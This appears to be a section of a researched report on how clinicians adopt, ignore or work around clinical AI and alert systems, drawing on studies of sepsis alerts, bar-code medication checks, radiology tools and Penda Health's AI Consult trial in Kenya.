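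Such trials are feasible. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes one in Thailand in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a larger trial, across 74 hospital units, of a system that used nurses' notes and observations and was designed to warn of deterioration in general rather than sepsis. In that trial, 0.55% of patients died with the system in use and 0.95% without it.

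### Pennsylvania: alerts that seldom changed care

In a survey by Ginestra and colleagues (2019), clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals said that a machine-learning alert called Early Warning System 2.0 seldom changed care.

The figures only partly support inaccurate alerts as the explanation. *Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that the Pennsylvania algorithm had a sensitivity of 26% and wrongly flagged 2% of patients without sepsis. If 2% of patients had sepsis, about one alert in five would have been right, not far below the one in four for TREWS. The larger difference is that the Pennsylvania algorithm missed about three quarters of cases. If the cases it caught were mostly the obvious ones, staff would have learned little even from its correct alerts.

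Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues later interviewed 15 nurses, doctors and other clinicians there for *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (2022). Some remembered the earlier alerts as frequent, inaccurate and disruptive. One nurse thought they had helped to pick up slight trends. She believed the hospital had since withdrawn them but wasn't sure, because it was hard for her to tell whether they had been withdrawn or had just stopped appearing. Another clinician described dismissing sepsis prompts more times than they could count, "just to get it off the screen". These are the recollections of a few volunteers, so they can't show how often anyone dismissed the alerts.

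### Massachusetts: a useful page that few people acted on

Massachusetts General Hospital tried an emergency department alert for unfinished sepsis care rather than for sepsis itself. Once a clinician had agreed with a separate prompt that sepsis was likely, the software checked whether the patient had received the recommended tests and antibiotics. If a step was still missing an hour before it was due, the software paged both the senior doctor and the clinician placing the orders. The hospital limited this to two rounds of pages per patient, and senior doctors received about one page per shift.

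*Design and Implementation of a Real-time Monitoring Platform for Optimal Sepsis Care* (Lee, Aaronson and colleagues, 2021) followed 711 encounters over 48 days. Staff completed 125 of the 327 missing steps (38.2%) within an hour of being paged.

| Missing step | Completed after a page |
|---|---|
| Repeat lactate test | 86 of 106 (81%) |
| Blood cultures | 18 of 68 (26%) |
| First lactate test | 4 of 17 (24%) |
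| Antibiotics | 17 of 136 (12.5%) |

Without the repeat lactate tests, the rate falls to 18%. There was also no comparison group, so some of the completed steps might have happened anyway. Lee and colleagues think that most of the 125 would otherwise have been missed, but a nurse may already have planned a repeat test that is due within the hour.

The other 202 pages can't be called silent disuse, because doctors may have learned more about the patient and decided that sepsis was unlikely, which Lee and colleagues consider an important reason, or may have given the antibiotics slightly late. The software gave them no way to report a change of mind. A doctor who disagrees with a TREWS alert can answer no and still count as a user, but in Massachusetts the same doctor would be counted as not following the page.

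Clinicians thought much more highly of the pages than their responses to them would suggest. In the pilot, clinicians rated the page helpful in 87% of 70 survey responses. The survey had a low response rate, and people who liked the pages may have been more willing to fill it in.

### Sending the alert to a response team

A hospital can also stop relying on the patient's own doctor or nurse to respond to alerts. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital system in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk that a patient will get seriously worse for any reason, not just sepsis. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, published in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that RWJBarnabas chose to alert the rapid response team rather than the attending doctor or bedside nurse. The software notifies the team automatically when a patient's score reaches 60.

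RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reported on a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals. The share of high-risk hospital stays in which the rapid response team was activated rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and the death rate fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. After adjustment for risk, the odds of death were 18% lower. Transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

Automatic notification removes one person's chance to ignore the alert, but somebody still has to decide how to respond. More than 60% of high-risk stays had no activation even under the new system. The team may have checked many of those patients' records and rightly decided not to intervene, or it may have developed alert fatigue. The published rates can't distinguish these possibilities. To find out, a hospital would have to log the team's responses as carefully as Johns Hopkins logged its doctors'.

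The results don't prove that early bedside intervention can reverse deterioration, although HIT Consultant (2026) wrote that they "proved" it. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower the death rate from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, while activations rose by about 12 per 100. If the additional activations were the only cause, more than one in four of them must have saved a life, which is hard to believe. Some activations may have come earlier than they would have before, which would help. But the hospitals had also trained their staff and added alerts to the patient record, and the researchers credit the combination.

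At Kaiser Permanente's 21 hospitals in Northern California, deterioration alerts go first to a regional team of specially trained nurses. They review the patient's record and contact the hospital's response team only if someone needs to go to the bedside. Because reading alerts is their job, these nurses don't have to leave another patient to do it. Patients covered by the system had fewer intensive care admissions (17.7% against 20.9%) and shorter stays, though this comparison wasn't randomised either.

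### What the answered alerts had in common

TREWS had most of the features people recommend for a decision aid. It flagged only 6.7% of encounters, whereas Epic's first model flagged 18% of hospitalisations at Michigan. It gave reasons for its alerts, let clinicians finish what they were doing, and had local champions and a team watching the response. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a community hospital where TREWS also followed a cruder pop-up alert, so staff there may have welcomed it partly because they remembered the old one.

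Any of these could explain the 89%, and the other deployments do little to narrow the list. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* gives much of the credit to involving clinicians in the design. Massachusetts General also consulted its emergency staff, revised the pages in response to their comments and kept the number of pages low, but staff completed only 38% of the missing steps. Timing may have helped TREWS. Nemati and colleagues argue that it delays alerts until symptoms are visible, which would make the alerts easier to confirm but less likely to give a doctor new information.

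The differences within TREWS are better evidence, because everyone had the same software. They suggest that where people work, how recently they have used the tool and how many alerts they receive all affect whether they answer, but these effects are modest. A 22% difference between departments is far too small to explain a gap between 13% and 89%, most of which could come from definitions, accuracy or how each hospital introduced its alert.

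A hospital could learn more by varying one feature at a time, for instance showing the reasons for an alert on half of its wards and hiding them on the rest. It would need to count dismissed and unanswered alerts separately, and to continue for well over a year.

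## What interviews and observation show about workarounds

A hospital that counts dismissed alerts separately from unanswered ones still won't know why staff dismissed an alert. Researchers have to ask staff or watch them work to find out. Watching also reveals workarounds that leave the same usage record as proper use.

### How nurses got around a bar-code check

The classic study of workarounds in hospitals concerns bar-code scanning, a simpler technology than AI. Many hospitals put bar codes on medicines and patients' wristbands. Before giving a drug, the nurse scans both, and software compares them with the patient's orders. If the patient, drug, dose or time is wrong, the software raises an alert. The nurse can override it, but has to give a reason.

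In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied these checks at five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They made 62 structured observations, shadowed 31 nurses, and interviewed 29 nurses as well as pharmacists, managers and IT staff. They also attended staff meetings, helped one hospital list the ways its process could fail, and analysed a month of override records covering about 308,000 doses.

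They found 15 types of workaround. In seven of them, staff left out a step, such as scanning the wristband. In another seven, they added or changed a step, for instance by scanning a spare copy of the wristband's bar code that they had stuck to a doorframe or hung from a belt. The remaining type was recording a drug as given before the patient had taken it. The researchers also listed 31 probable causes:

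| Kind of cause | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends tablets of the wrong strength |
| Technology | 11 | A battery dies |
| Task | 3 | Scanning is slower than other methods |
| Surroundings | 3 | The nurse can't hear the alarm over other noise |
| Patient | 2 | Scanning would wake the patient |

Battery failures, for example, could lead to medication errors. The scanners worked with computers on wheeled carts, whose batteries sometimes failed. Staff kept the batteries charging continually, which made them fail sooner. A cart that depends on a hallway socket can't go to the bedside, so the nurse would scan the medicines in the hallway, then take them and the scanner into the room and scan the patient there. If she had the wrong patient, the warning appeared on the screen in the hallway, where she couldn't see it. She could therefore give someone another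 patient's medicine even though she had scanned everything and had no objection to the check.

Researchers would have learned little of this from the override records alone. Nurses overrode the check for 10.3% of doses, and in about 77% of those cases the recorded reason was just that the bar code would not scan. Koppel and colleagues cite the records as a source for only three of the 15 workarounds. A nurse who scans the copy on the doorframe doesn't override anything, so the database shows a correctly identified patient.

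The nurses still used the system. In one year at four of the hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led them to switch to a different drug or patient. Staff were also open about the system's faults and often reported the workarounds, which committees routinely discussed. Changes to the software and to hospital policies reduced several workarounds, but complaints clearly didn't eliminate them all.

Similar workarounds persist with newer equipment. *I know I shouldn't but …* (2025) describes nurses who left the computer in the corridor and memorised which medicines to give. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review from the same year, still lists problems with the bar codes on drugs and wristbands.

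### Radiologists who opened the results and ignored them

Usage records would have been just as misleading about the radiologists in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022). The researchers spent more than 500 hours over ten months watching 40 radiologists at a large American teaching hospital, and conducted 33 interviews. They documented over 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without.

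Three departments each had an AI tool for a different task. Radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the AI's result. All three departments would therefore have appeared as users in a log of opened results, but only the lung specialists regularly took the results into account.

| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images available | Detailed CT scan in many layers | Eight mammogram views, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of the hand |
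| AI agreed with the radiologist | In a minority of cases | Infrequently | In about a third of cases |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the area again, and often changed the diagnosis | Glanced at the area and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again, and rarely changed the answer |

None of the tools explained its results. Lebovitz and colleagues argue that the lung specialists could use theirs because they had a way to investigate when the AI disagreed with them. They went back to the spot the AI had marked, scrolled through the layers around it, changed the contrast and compared older scans. Sometimes they found something real that they had missed, which gave them a reason to keep checking.

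The breast specialists saw over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. Most of their disagreements with the AI were about tissue they had already judged to be normal. A radiologist who had found a suspicious area would not cancel a biopsy just because the software hadn't marked it. The AI's result could therefore change care only when it pointed to something new, and years of experience had taught the specialists that it seldom did.

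The bone-age tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", but the radiologists compared each X-ray with textbook images at one-year intervals and could not tell where the extra months came from. Yet in published tests, the tool had matched radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases. The tool and radiologists could still often disagree about the exact age, because two estimates a year apart can both be within the normal range. Many of the disagreements that frustrated the radiologists may therefore have made no difference to the diagnosis.

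The lung specialists differed from the other departments in several ways at once, including their images and their workload, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most. Lebovitz and colleagues also couldn't tell whether ignoring the AI harmed anyone, because they lacked long-term patient outcomes. In one breast case, the AI had not marked an area that worried a radiologist, and a colleague later judged that area benign after more tests. Following the AI might have spared the patient those tests, but nobody could yet be sure the area was harmless.

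### Checking an alert versus understanding it

*Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports interviews with 20 doctors and nurses who used TREWS at a 285-bed community hospital. They didn't think they needed much explanation from the tool, although the radiologists' frustration suggests that AI tools should explain themselves. None of them fully understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that it just checked whether measurements had passed fixed limits. They said they had come to trust it by watching how it behaved with different patients and through recommendations from colleagues.

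They could also look at the patient, much as the lung specialists could go back to the scan. Being able to check an alert may therefore matter more than knowing how the software produced it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) provides some support for this. In the study, 24 intensive care clinicians thought aloud while treating past sepsis cases with advice from an AI model on fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Explanations made the clinicians more confident in the AI but had no apparent effect on how often they followed its advice.

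Sivaraman and colleagues also found that clinicians' responses were more varied than accepting or rejecting the advice. Some ignored the AI throughout, and some accepted at least part of its advice every time. Others accepted or rejected the whole recommendation case by case, or followed one part and changed or delayed another. A log that recorded only whether the final treatment matched the advice would not distinguish a doctor who accepted the drug but halved the fluid from one who never read the advice.

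The TREWS interviews may make explanations seem less important than they are. TREWS already gave reasons for its alerts, and the alert it replaced had annoyed the clinicians. One doctor recalled that the old system kept prompting for a repeat lactate test, even after the doctor or a colleague had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. The research team also had commercial ties to Bayesian Health.

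### When an alert helps someone who already knows

How useful an alert is also depends on who receives it. *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* draws on interviews with 22 nurses and senior doctors at three English hospital trusts, and on 12 observation sessions at two of them. Staff generally said that the alerts became less useful as people gained experience with sepsis, and were less useful in units with more senior staff per patient, such as intensive care. The decision rule predicts this, because experienced staff already suspect more of the true cases.

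But an emergency consultant at one of the trusts valued the alerts because there were some 60 patients to keep track of, too many for one doctor to examine. A nurse on a team that responds to deteriorating patients said the alerts also helped junior staff ask for help, because "they cannot ignore it". A junior nurse may already suspect sepsis but hesitate to disturb a consultant, and the alert gives a reason to call. The earlier estimate of q for Epic's model counted alerts as useless if staff had already acted in time, so it would miss any such help that came earlier in the process.

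Many trainee doctors at Penn State's Hershey Medical Center didn't know what their sepsis alert could do, according to a March 2022 survey published in 2026 in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*. The alert, which used fixed criteria rather than a learned model, popped up every time a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met the criteria. From there, the doctor could open a "sepsis advisor" with recent test results, allergies and suggested antibiotics.

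Only nine of the 80 trainees who knew about the alert had ever used the advisor. But 23 of the 80 didn't know they could open the advisor from the alert, so many of them had probably never tried it, rather than quietly stopped using it.

Likewise, 36 of the 80 didn't know how to suppress the alert. Selecting a reason for not treating the patient would have silenced it for a while, but nothing on the screen explained this. Someone who dismissed the alert the quickest way would see it again the next time they opened the chart. The hospital's records would then show repeated overrides that looked like alert fatigue, though a badly labelled menu was part of the problem.

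Of the 67 trainees who found the alert or the advisor unhelpful, 50 said that it flagged patients who didn't have sepsis and 46 said that it flagged patients already on treatment. The menu had no option for reporting that a patient was already on treatment. Of the same 67, 59 agreed with a plan to switch the alert off temporarily. These numbers are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how common it is, because only 92 of the 673 trainees invited replied, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

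### The nurses who kept Sepsis Watch in use

Unofficial work can also keep a tool in use. Duke University's hospital developed Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning system that estimates emergency patients' risk of sepsis. Rapid response nurses monitored its scores and passed warnings to the patients' doctors. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) describes the work needed to fit this arrangement into the hospital's routine.

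A nurse who tells a doctor that software has found a problem with the doctor's patient is going against the usual hierarchy. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that Dina Sarro, one of the nurses, met with indifference and sometimes suspicion. When doctors asked why the system had flagged a patient, she had no good answer. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* describes how the nurses learned when and how to approach doctors, using what they knew of the team's schedules. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" and argue that hospitals tend to overlook it.

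This makes Sepsis Watch's usage figures harder to interpret. The software could record that a nurse had opened a warning, but if a doctor then dismissed her concern in conversation, there would be no record unless somebody wrote it down. The tool's success also depended partly on the nurses' tact. If they moved to other jobs, doctors might stop acting on the warnings even if the model stayed just as accurate.

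Elish had already written about Sepsis Watch in *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (2018), which drew on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation. She knew the project well and wasn't a complete outsider. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), which she co-wrote with members of Duke's team, was the work of people who had helped to develop and evaluate the tool. The research is therefore more convincing about the nurses' work than about whether the tool was worthwhile.

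### A sepsis alert for a dialysis patient

At a hospital in Nevada, a nurse named Adam Hart openly refused to follow the instructions that came with a sepsis alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) tells the story from his point of view. A few years before the article appeared, Hart was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure and the computer flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

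Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear extra fluid properly, and he feared it would end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A doctor who overheard ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The alert may well have been right that the woman had sepsis. The problem was the protocol, which turned a sepsis prediction into an instruction about fluids without allowing for her kidneys. A more accurate model would not have helped, because it would still have flagged her if she had sepsis.

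Hart's refusal was what Hirschman calls voice, and it was uncomfortable for him because his colleague took it as defiance. A less confident nurse might have set up the fluids, run them very slowly and recorded that she had followed the protocol. The hospital would then have counted the case as a success. Koppel and colleagues found a similar workaround, in which nurses gave part of a dose but recorded the full dose.

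The story depends on Hart's memory, and the hospital said it could not comment on a specific case. The AI Incident Database (2026) lists the story as an incident, but its only report is a copy of the same article, so the listing isn't independent confirmation. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the patient.

Other nurses told Scientific American about tools that took up their time. Elven Mitchell, who works at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, estimated that half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That would be an excellent rate for a sepsis model, but hospital policy required staff to assess every flagged patient, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. He objects to the burden of checking, which is c in the decision rule. His account also suggests that having a separate team review alerts first doesn't always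 spare bedside nurses that work. Kaiser Permanente responded that its tools support clinicians and that it tests and monitors them.

*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, November 2026) describes nursing with many such tools at once. Wells and Park held focus groups with nurses, and their report opens with a shift worked by "Susan", a fictional nurse whose day combines real nurses' experiences. She encounters at least eight kinds of AI, corrects mistakes in AI-written patient summaries, and can't find anyone with the power to override the scheduling software. If her day is realistic, a nurse might ignore a fairly good alert because she also has seven other systems to deal with. She also can't quietly stop using the software that sets her schedule.

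Their publisher, the AI Now Institute, is an advocacy organisation that criticises the power of AI companies, and the report argues that hospitals are adopting these tools rapidly and haphazardly, putting workers and patients at risk. A composite character is a reasonable way to describe nurses' experiences while protecting their identities, but it can't show how common those experiences are. Wells and Park also cite the Scientific American article, so the two accounts are not entirely independent.

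### Sorting the reasons

Reinmund and colleagues identified 11 kinds of problem that offer a way to organise these cases. They observed an English programme to prevent falls among older people for over 100 hours, carried out 53 interviews, reviewed 22 studies of machine learning in healthcare and social welfare, and held workshops with 15 practitioners. Three of the 11 kinds are especially relevant to why people set a tool's output aside.

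| Reason | Example | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| The user relies on information the tool lacks ("hidden predictors") | A chest sensor could not detect slurred speech, an early sign of stroke | Add the information, or tell users what is missing |
| The tool predicts something other than what the user has to decide ("mismatched objectives") | The child welfare software predicts long-term risk rather than immediate danger | Predict something else, or use the prediction for a different decision |
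| The output doesn't reach the person deciding ("decision point disconnect") | A wrong-patient warning appears on a cart in the hallway | Move the warning |

The sensor in the first row was the BioButton, which the University of California's Davis hospital tried on a cancer ward in 2023. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that managers had promoted it for detecting strokes, although it measured only vital signs such as heart rate, temperature and breathing. The hospital dropped it after about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitors, so it was decommissioned rather than quietly abandoned.

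Some cases fit more than one category. The dialysis catheter could count as a hidden predictor, since Hart could see it and the sepsis model may not have used it. But mismatched objectives is the better description, because adding the catheter to the model's inputs would only have improved its estimate of whether the woman had sepsis, and Hart had to decide whether fluids were safe for her. The mismatch came from how the hospital used the alert rather than from the model's design.

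The categories also leave out some common complaints. More than two thirds of the dissatisfied Penn State trainees complained about alerts that were correct but came after treatment had started, and none of the 11 categories specifically covers these. Reinmund and colleagues deliberately excluded purely technical failures, so there is also no separate category for a tool that is wrong too often. A hospital that used their list to classify overrides would need to add both.

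### The people missing from the interviews

People who have quietly given up on a tool are probably the least likely to volunteer for an interview about it. The TREWS researchers interviewed clinicians who used the system in their daily work, and in the English study, researchers at each trust chose whom to invite. Both sets of interviewees may have viewed the alerts more favourably than their colleagues did. Observation is less prone to this bias because the researcher can watch whoever is on shift.

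People may also behave differently when someone is watching. The nurses in Koppel and colleagues' study knew they were being observed, and the observers expected this to make the nurses follow the rules more closely. If so, workarounds were more common than they appeared. Researchers at four Dutch hospitals tried to avoid this problem by disguising the purpose of their observations (*Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*).

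People may also invent respectable reasons for a habit. "The alert is usually wrong" sounds better than "I stopped reading it", and the speaker may sincerely believe it. Doctors who used TREWS said that an alert might make them think of another diagnosis, but denied that it swayed them. They may have been right, or they may have preferred to see themselves as in charge. In Sivaraman and colleagues' experiment, clinicians thought better of the AI when they saw explanations, but their decisions hardly changed, so what people say about a tool can be a poor guide to how they use it.

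Researchers could check some of these reasons against the records. If a doctor says she dismisses sepsis alerts because her patients are already on antibiotics, the times of her antibiotic orders will show how often that is true. The Penn State survey was anonymous, which may have encouraged honest answers but meant that nobody could compare a trainee's complaints with the alerts the trainee had received.

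## A randomised rollout in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has introduced two versions of an AI tool called AI Consult since 2024. The tool uses a large language model from OpenAI, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to read a clinician's notes during a visit and comment on them. The same log recorded clinicians' use of the tool and their opinions of it. Researchers have measured how often clinicians used the two versions, what they thought of the advice and whether it changed their notes.

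Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers rather than doctors. They diagnose and prescribe on their own after three years of study and a supervised year of practice. They see patients of all ages with all kinds of complaints, often with no specialist to ask, so a second opinion should help them more than it would help an experienced consultant.

### A button that clinicians had to press

The first version, from February 2024, ran only when the clinician clicked a button. The clinician then chose a type of feedback, such as a one-paragraph summary or a longer commentary with teaching points, and the software sent the notes, without the patient's name, to the model.

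*Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) examined the logs of 258,106 visits over eight months. Clinicians used the tool in 56,050 of them (21.7%), and the monthly share rose from 4% to 47%. The low average mostly reflects a slow start, when many clinicians had yet to take up the tool, so it isn't evidence that clinicians quietly stopped using it.

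But average use can rise even when some clinicians have stopped using the tool. The log extracts the researchers received listed the visit, clinic, date, type of feedback, number of uses and any rating, but not the clinician, so a clinic where everyone used the tool in half of their visits would look the same as one where half of the staff always used it and the other half had stopped.

Penda's staff later gave a higher figure, writing in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) that the first version reached about 60% of visits. The gap between 47% and 60% is probably because the two teams covered different dates and counted different visits. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports about 26,000 clinical consultations a month, whereas Obong'o and colleagues'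 total averages 32,000 visits a month and seems to include some, such as laboratory and pharmacy visits, in which clinicians almost never used the tool.

On the narrower count, clinicians used AI Consult in 46.8% of consultations from July to September 2024. Use was still rising and, judging by the monthly number of requests, reached about 54% in September. Seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60% by then, although one was still at 41%. Penda didn't introduce the second version until January 2025, so overall use could well have reached 60% before then. Korom and colleagues give no date or count for their figure, so we can't confirm that it did.

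### What the ratings left out

Clinicians could give each response a thumbs up or a thumbs down. They rated 31% of responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. But the ratings covered at most about 9% of visits. In the rest, clinicians either didn't ask for advice or didn't rate it.

The opinions of clinicians who didn't use the tool matter most for understanding silent disuse. A clinician who decides after a week that the tool is useless will stop pressing the button and won't give it any more thumbs-down ratings. The approval rate could rise as dissatisfied clinicians stop using the tool.

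To find out why staff didn't consult the tool, Obong'o and colleagues interviewed randomly chosen participants at eight clinics. Random selection should have brought in more sceptics than a call for volunteers. Clinicians often skipped the tool when a case looked familiar. One compared consulting it to typing one plus one into a calculator. Others complained that the internet connection failed or the system froze. They also complained that the AI recommended drugs they couldn't get in Kenya, tests their clinics didn't usually do, or treatment that departed from national guidelines. Four said it misidentified medicines, such as mistaking a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

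Seven interviewees described initial fear or scepticism, some of it unrelated to the quality of the advice, such as a worry that the AI would replace them. Nine interviewees thought the AI could lengthen a consultation, while 13 said it saved them from walking to another room to ask a colleague.

Obong'o and colleagues concluded that if clinicians have to ask a tool for help, overconfidence will keep them from asking when they need it. This is plausible, but the study couldn't test it. Skipping the tool for an ordinary cold is reasonable if the advice is unlikely to change anything. Nobody had checked whether clinicians made more mistakes in the visits where they felt sure of themselves.

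### When clinicians followed bad advice

Clinicians who pressed the button didn't necessarily take the advice, and the advice wasn't necessarily good. For the safety review by Agweyu and colleagues, a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. They compared the notes written before the clinician pressed the button with the AI's response and the final notes. In all of these visits, the AI gave the longer form of feedback.

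Clinicians made no changes in response to the AI in 917 visits (62%), minor changes in 358 and major changes in 194. Leaving the notes alone was often fine, since the reviewers saw no risk to the patient in 803 visits. But in 362 visits, clinicians went ahead with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice from the AI about it. The usage log records each of these as a visit in which the clinician used the tool.

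The reviewers also found potentially harmful advice in 115 responses (7.8%). The most common problems were unsuitable medicines and failure to mention a serious possible diagnosis. In 67 of these visits, the advice appeared fully or partly in the final record. Penda's follow-up found no patient who had come to harm as a result. Still, higher use of a safety tool isn't automatically safer, because a clinician who ignored the AI in one of those 67 visits might have given better care.

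Agweyu and colleagues calculated that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This difference may reflect a general tendency to leave notes as they are, rather than a preference for bad advice. Clinicians usually have to change a plan to follow a helpful warning, but harmful advice may only endorse the existing plan, so they can follow it by doing nothing. The researchers went back over the cases that reviewers had classed as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as the AI approving a wrong test or treatment that was already in the notes.

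Estimates of how often the advice was harmful also depend on who is judging. Penda's own quality team had earlier checked 100 randomly chosen cases and found no unsafe responses in the 99 they could assess. If 7.8% of responses had been harmful by that team's standards, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The independent panel was probably stricter, and a single reviewer contributed 10 of its 37 major concerns. The clinicians gave a thumbs down to only 0.5% of the responses they rated.

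### Red, yellow and green

Penda redesigned the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for it. The second version runs in the background and checks the notes whenever the clinician finishes a section, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means the tool found no problems. A yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. A red pop-up warns of a serious problem, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing but can still leave the plan unchanged.

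Korom and colleagues report that much depended on small decisions about timing. Penda first tried running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. An early design had no green tick, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. In another design, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check of notes the clinician was still writing, which could produce another red alert. Penda also relaxed the standard for a complete patient history, because the AI was flagging gaps that clinicians could not realistically fill.

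From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without it. For the comparison group, the software ran hidden in the background, so Penda could see how often those clinicians would have received a red alert and what they did without one.

The main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the AI's last check of any section was red. Suppose a clinician prescribes an antibiotic for a child with simple diarrhoea and gets a red alert. If she removes the antibiotic, the software checks again and will probably show green or yellow, but if she acknowledges the alert and keeps the prescription, the visit stays red. This rate is more informative than a count of acknowledgements, because every clinician who gets a red alert has to click past the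 pop-up.

Independent doctors who later reviewed a sample of visits found a treatment error in 68% of those where the treatment was left in red, compared with 54% for yellow and 34% for green. So the colours were informative, but the share of visits left in red isn't an error rate, because the doctors found no treatment error in about a third of the red cases. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after writing that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. For diagnostic tests, the colours seemed uninformative, with errors in about 30% of visits whatever the colour.

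### Why the alerts changed so little at first

In the first weeks, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, and clinicians who could see the alerts did barely better than those who couldn't. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and thought most were good, so they wanted to know why clinicians weren't acting on them.

Korom and colleagues list three possible reasons for a high left-in-red rate. Clinicians might not see the alerts, might see but not read them, or might read them and decide against the advice. Only the second is clearly silent disuse. The first is a technical fault, and the third could be good judgement. The rate would look the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different response from managers.

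Penda sent people to every clinic to watch clinicians at work. They found that with so many clinicians using the system at once, responses were arriving too late to be useful, a problem that testing had missed. Engineers rewrote the code to bring the average response time under three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so even a fast warning about the prescription would have come too late. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit.

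Clinicians therefore sometimes seemed to be ignoring the AI when it had failed to reach them in time. During this period, an infant died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts didn't display reliably in those early weeks and Penda wasn't yet tracking acknowledgements. A young adult with chest pain also died in the comparison group. The software had recorded red alerts in that case, but the clinician had no way of seeing them.

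Clinicians' ratings would not have alerted Penda to the problem. In the first two weeks, about 87% of ratings were positive, even though the alerts were having almost no effect on the left-in-red rate. Over the whole study, clinicians rated 12.5% of responses, and 94.5% of those ratings were positive.

### Coaching and comparison with colleagues

From March, Penda also worked on persuading clinicians. Respected colleagues at each clinic demonstrated how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which acting on a red alert had improved a patient's care. Managers tracked each clinician's left-in-red rate, told clinicians how they ranked against their peers, and arranged weekly coaching.

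Many clinicians were surprised by their ranking, which suggests that some had not realised how often they passed over alerts. If so, interviewing them about why they ignored the AI would have revealed little, so there is reason to show people their own figures before asking them for explanations.

By the end of the study, the group with the tool left about 20% of visits in red, while the comparison group stayed at about 40%. Random assignment makes it very likely that Penda's efforts caused the difference. It can't show how much came from coaching and how much from faster software, because Penda improved both at around the same time. Some staff may also learn to satisfy the software without improving care once managers score them on a number.

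The average includes a group who didn't respond. Among the clinicians who were best at resolving red alerts, the rate fell from 20% to zero. But those with the highest rates got worse again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they were generally disengaged. They are the most likely cases of silent disuse in the study, although some may have had good reasons to disagree with the AI. In a survey, every respondent with access to the tool said it improved their care, but only 36 of the 57 clinicians replied, and the disengaged ones were probably less likely to reply.

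### Fewer errors, at least in the notes

To measure quality, 108 doctors from around the world rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The reductions below are differences between clinicians who had the tool and those who didn't.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction after coaching began |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% | 32% |
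| Diagnostic tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could have been due to chance. After that they were statistically significant, in line with the fall in the left-in-red rate. Raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it. Clinicians working without the tool evidently needed help more often than they would have thought, which supports Obong'o and colleagues' suspicion that clinicians were overconfident.

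These figures need some caution because two doctors rating the same notes agreed only a little more often than chance about whether there was an error (0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). The raters also saw only the notes, and the AI prompted clinicians to write longer ones, so some of the apparent improvement may come from clinicians recording things they were already doing. This is most likely for history-taking, where the reduction was largest, and less likely for treatment, because it is clear from the notes whether a drug was prescribed.

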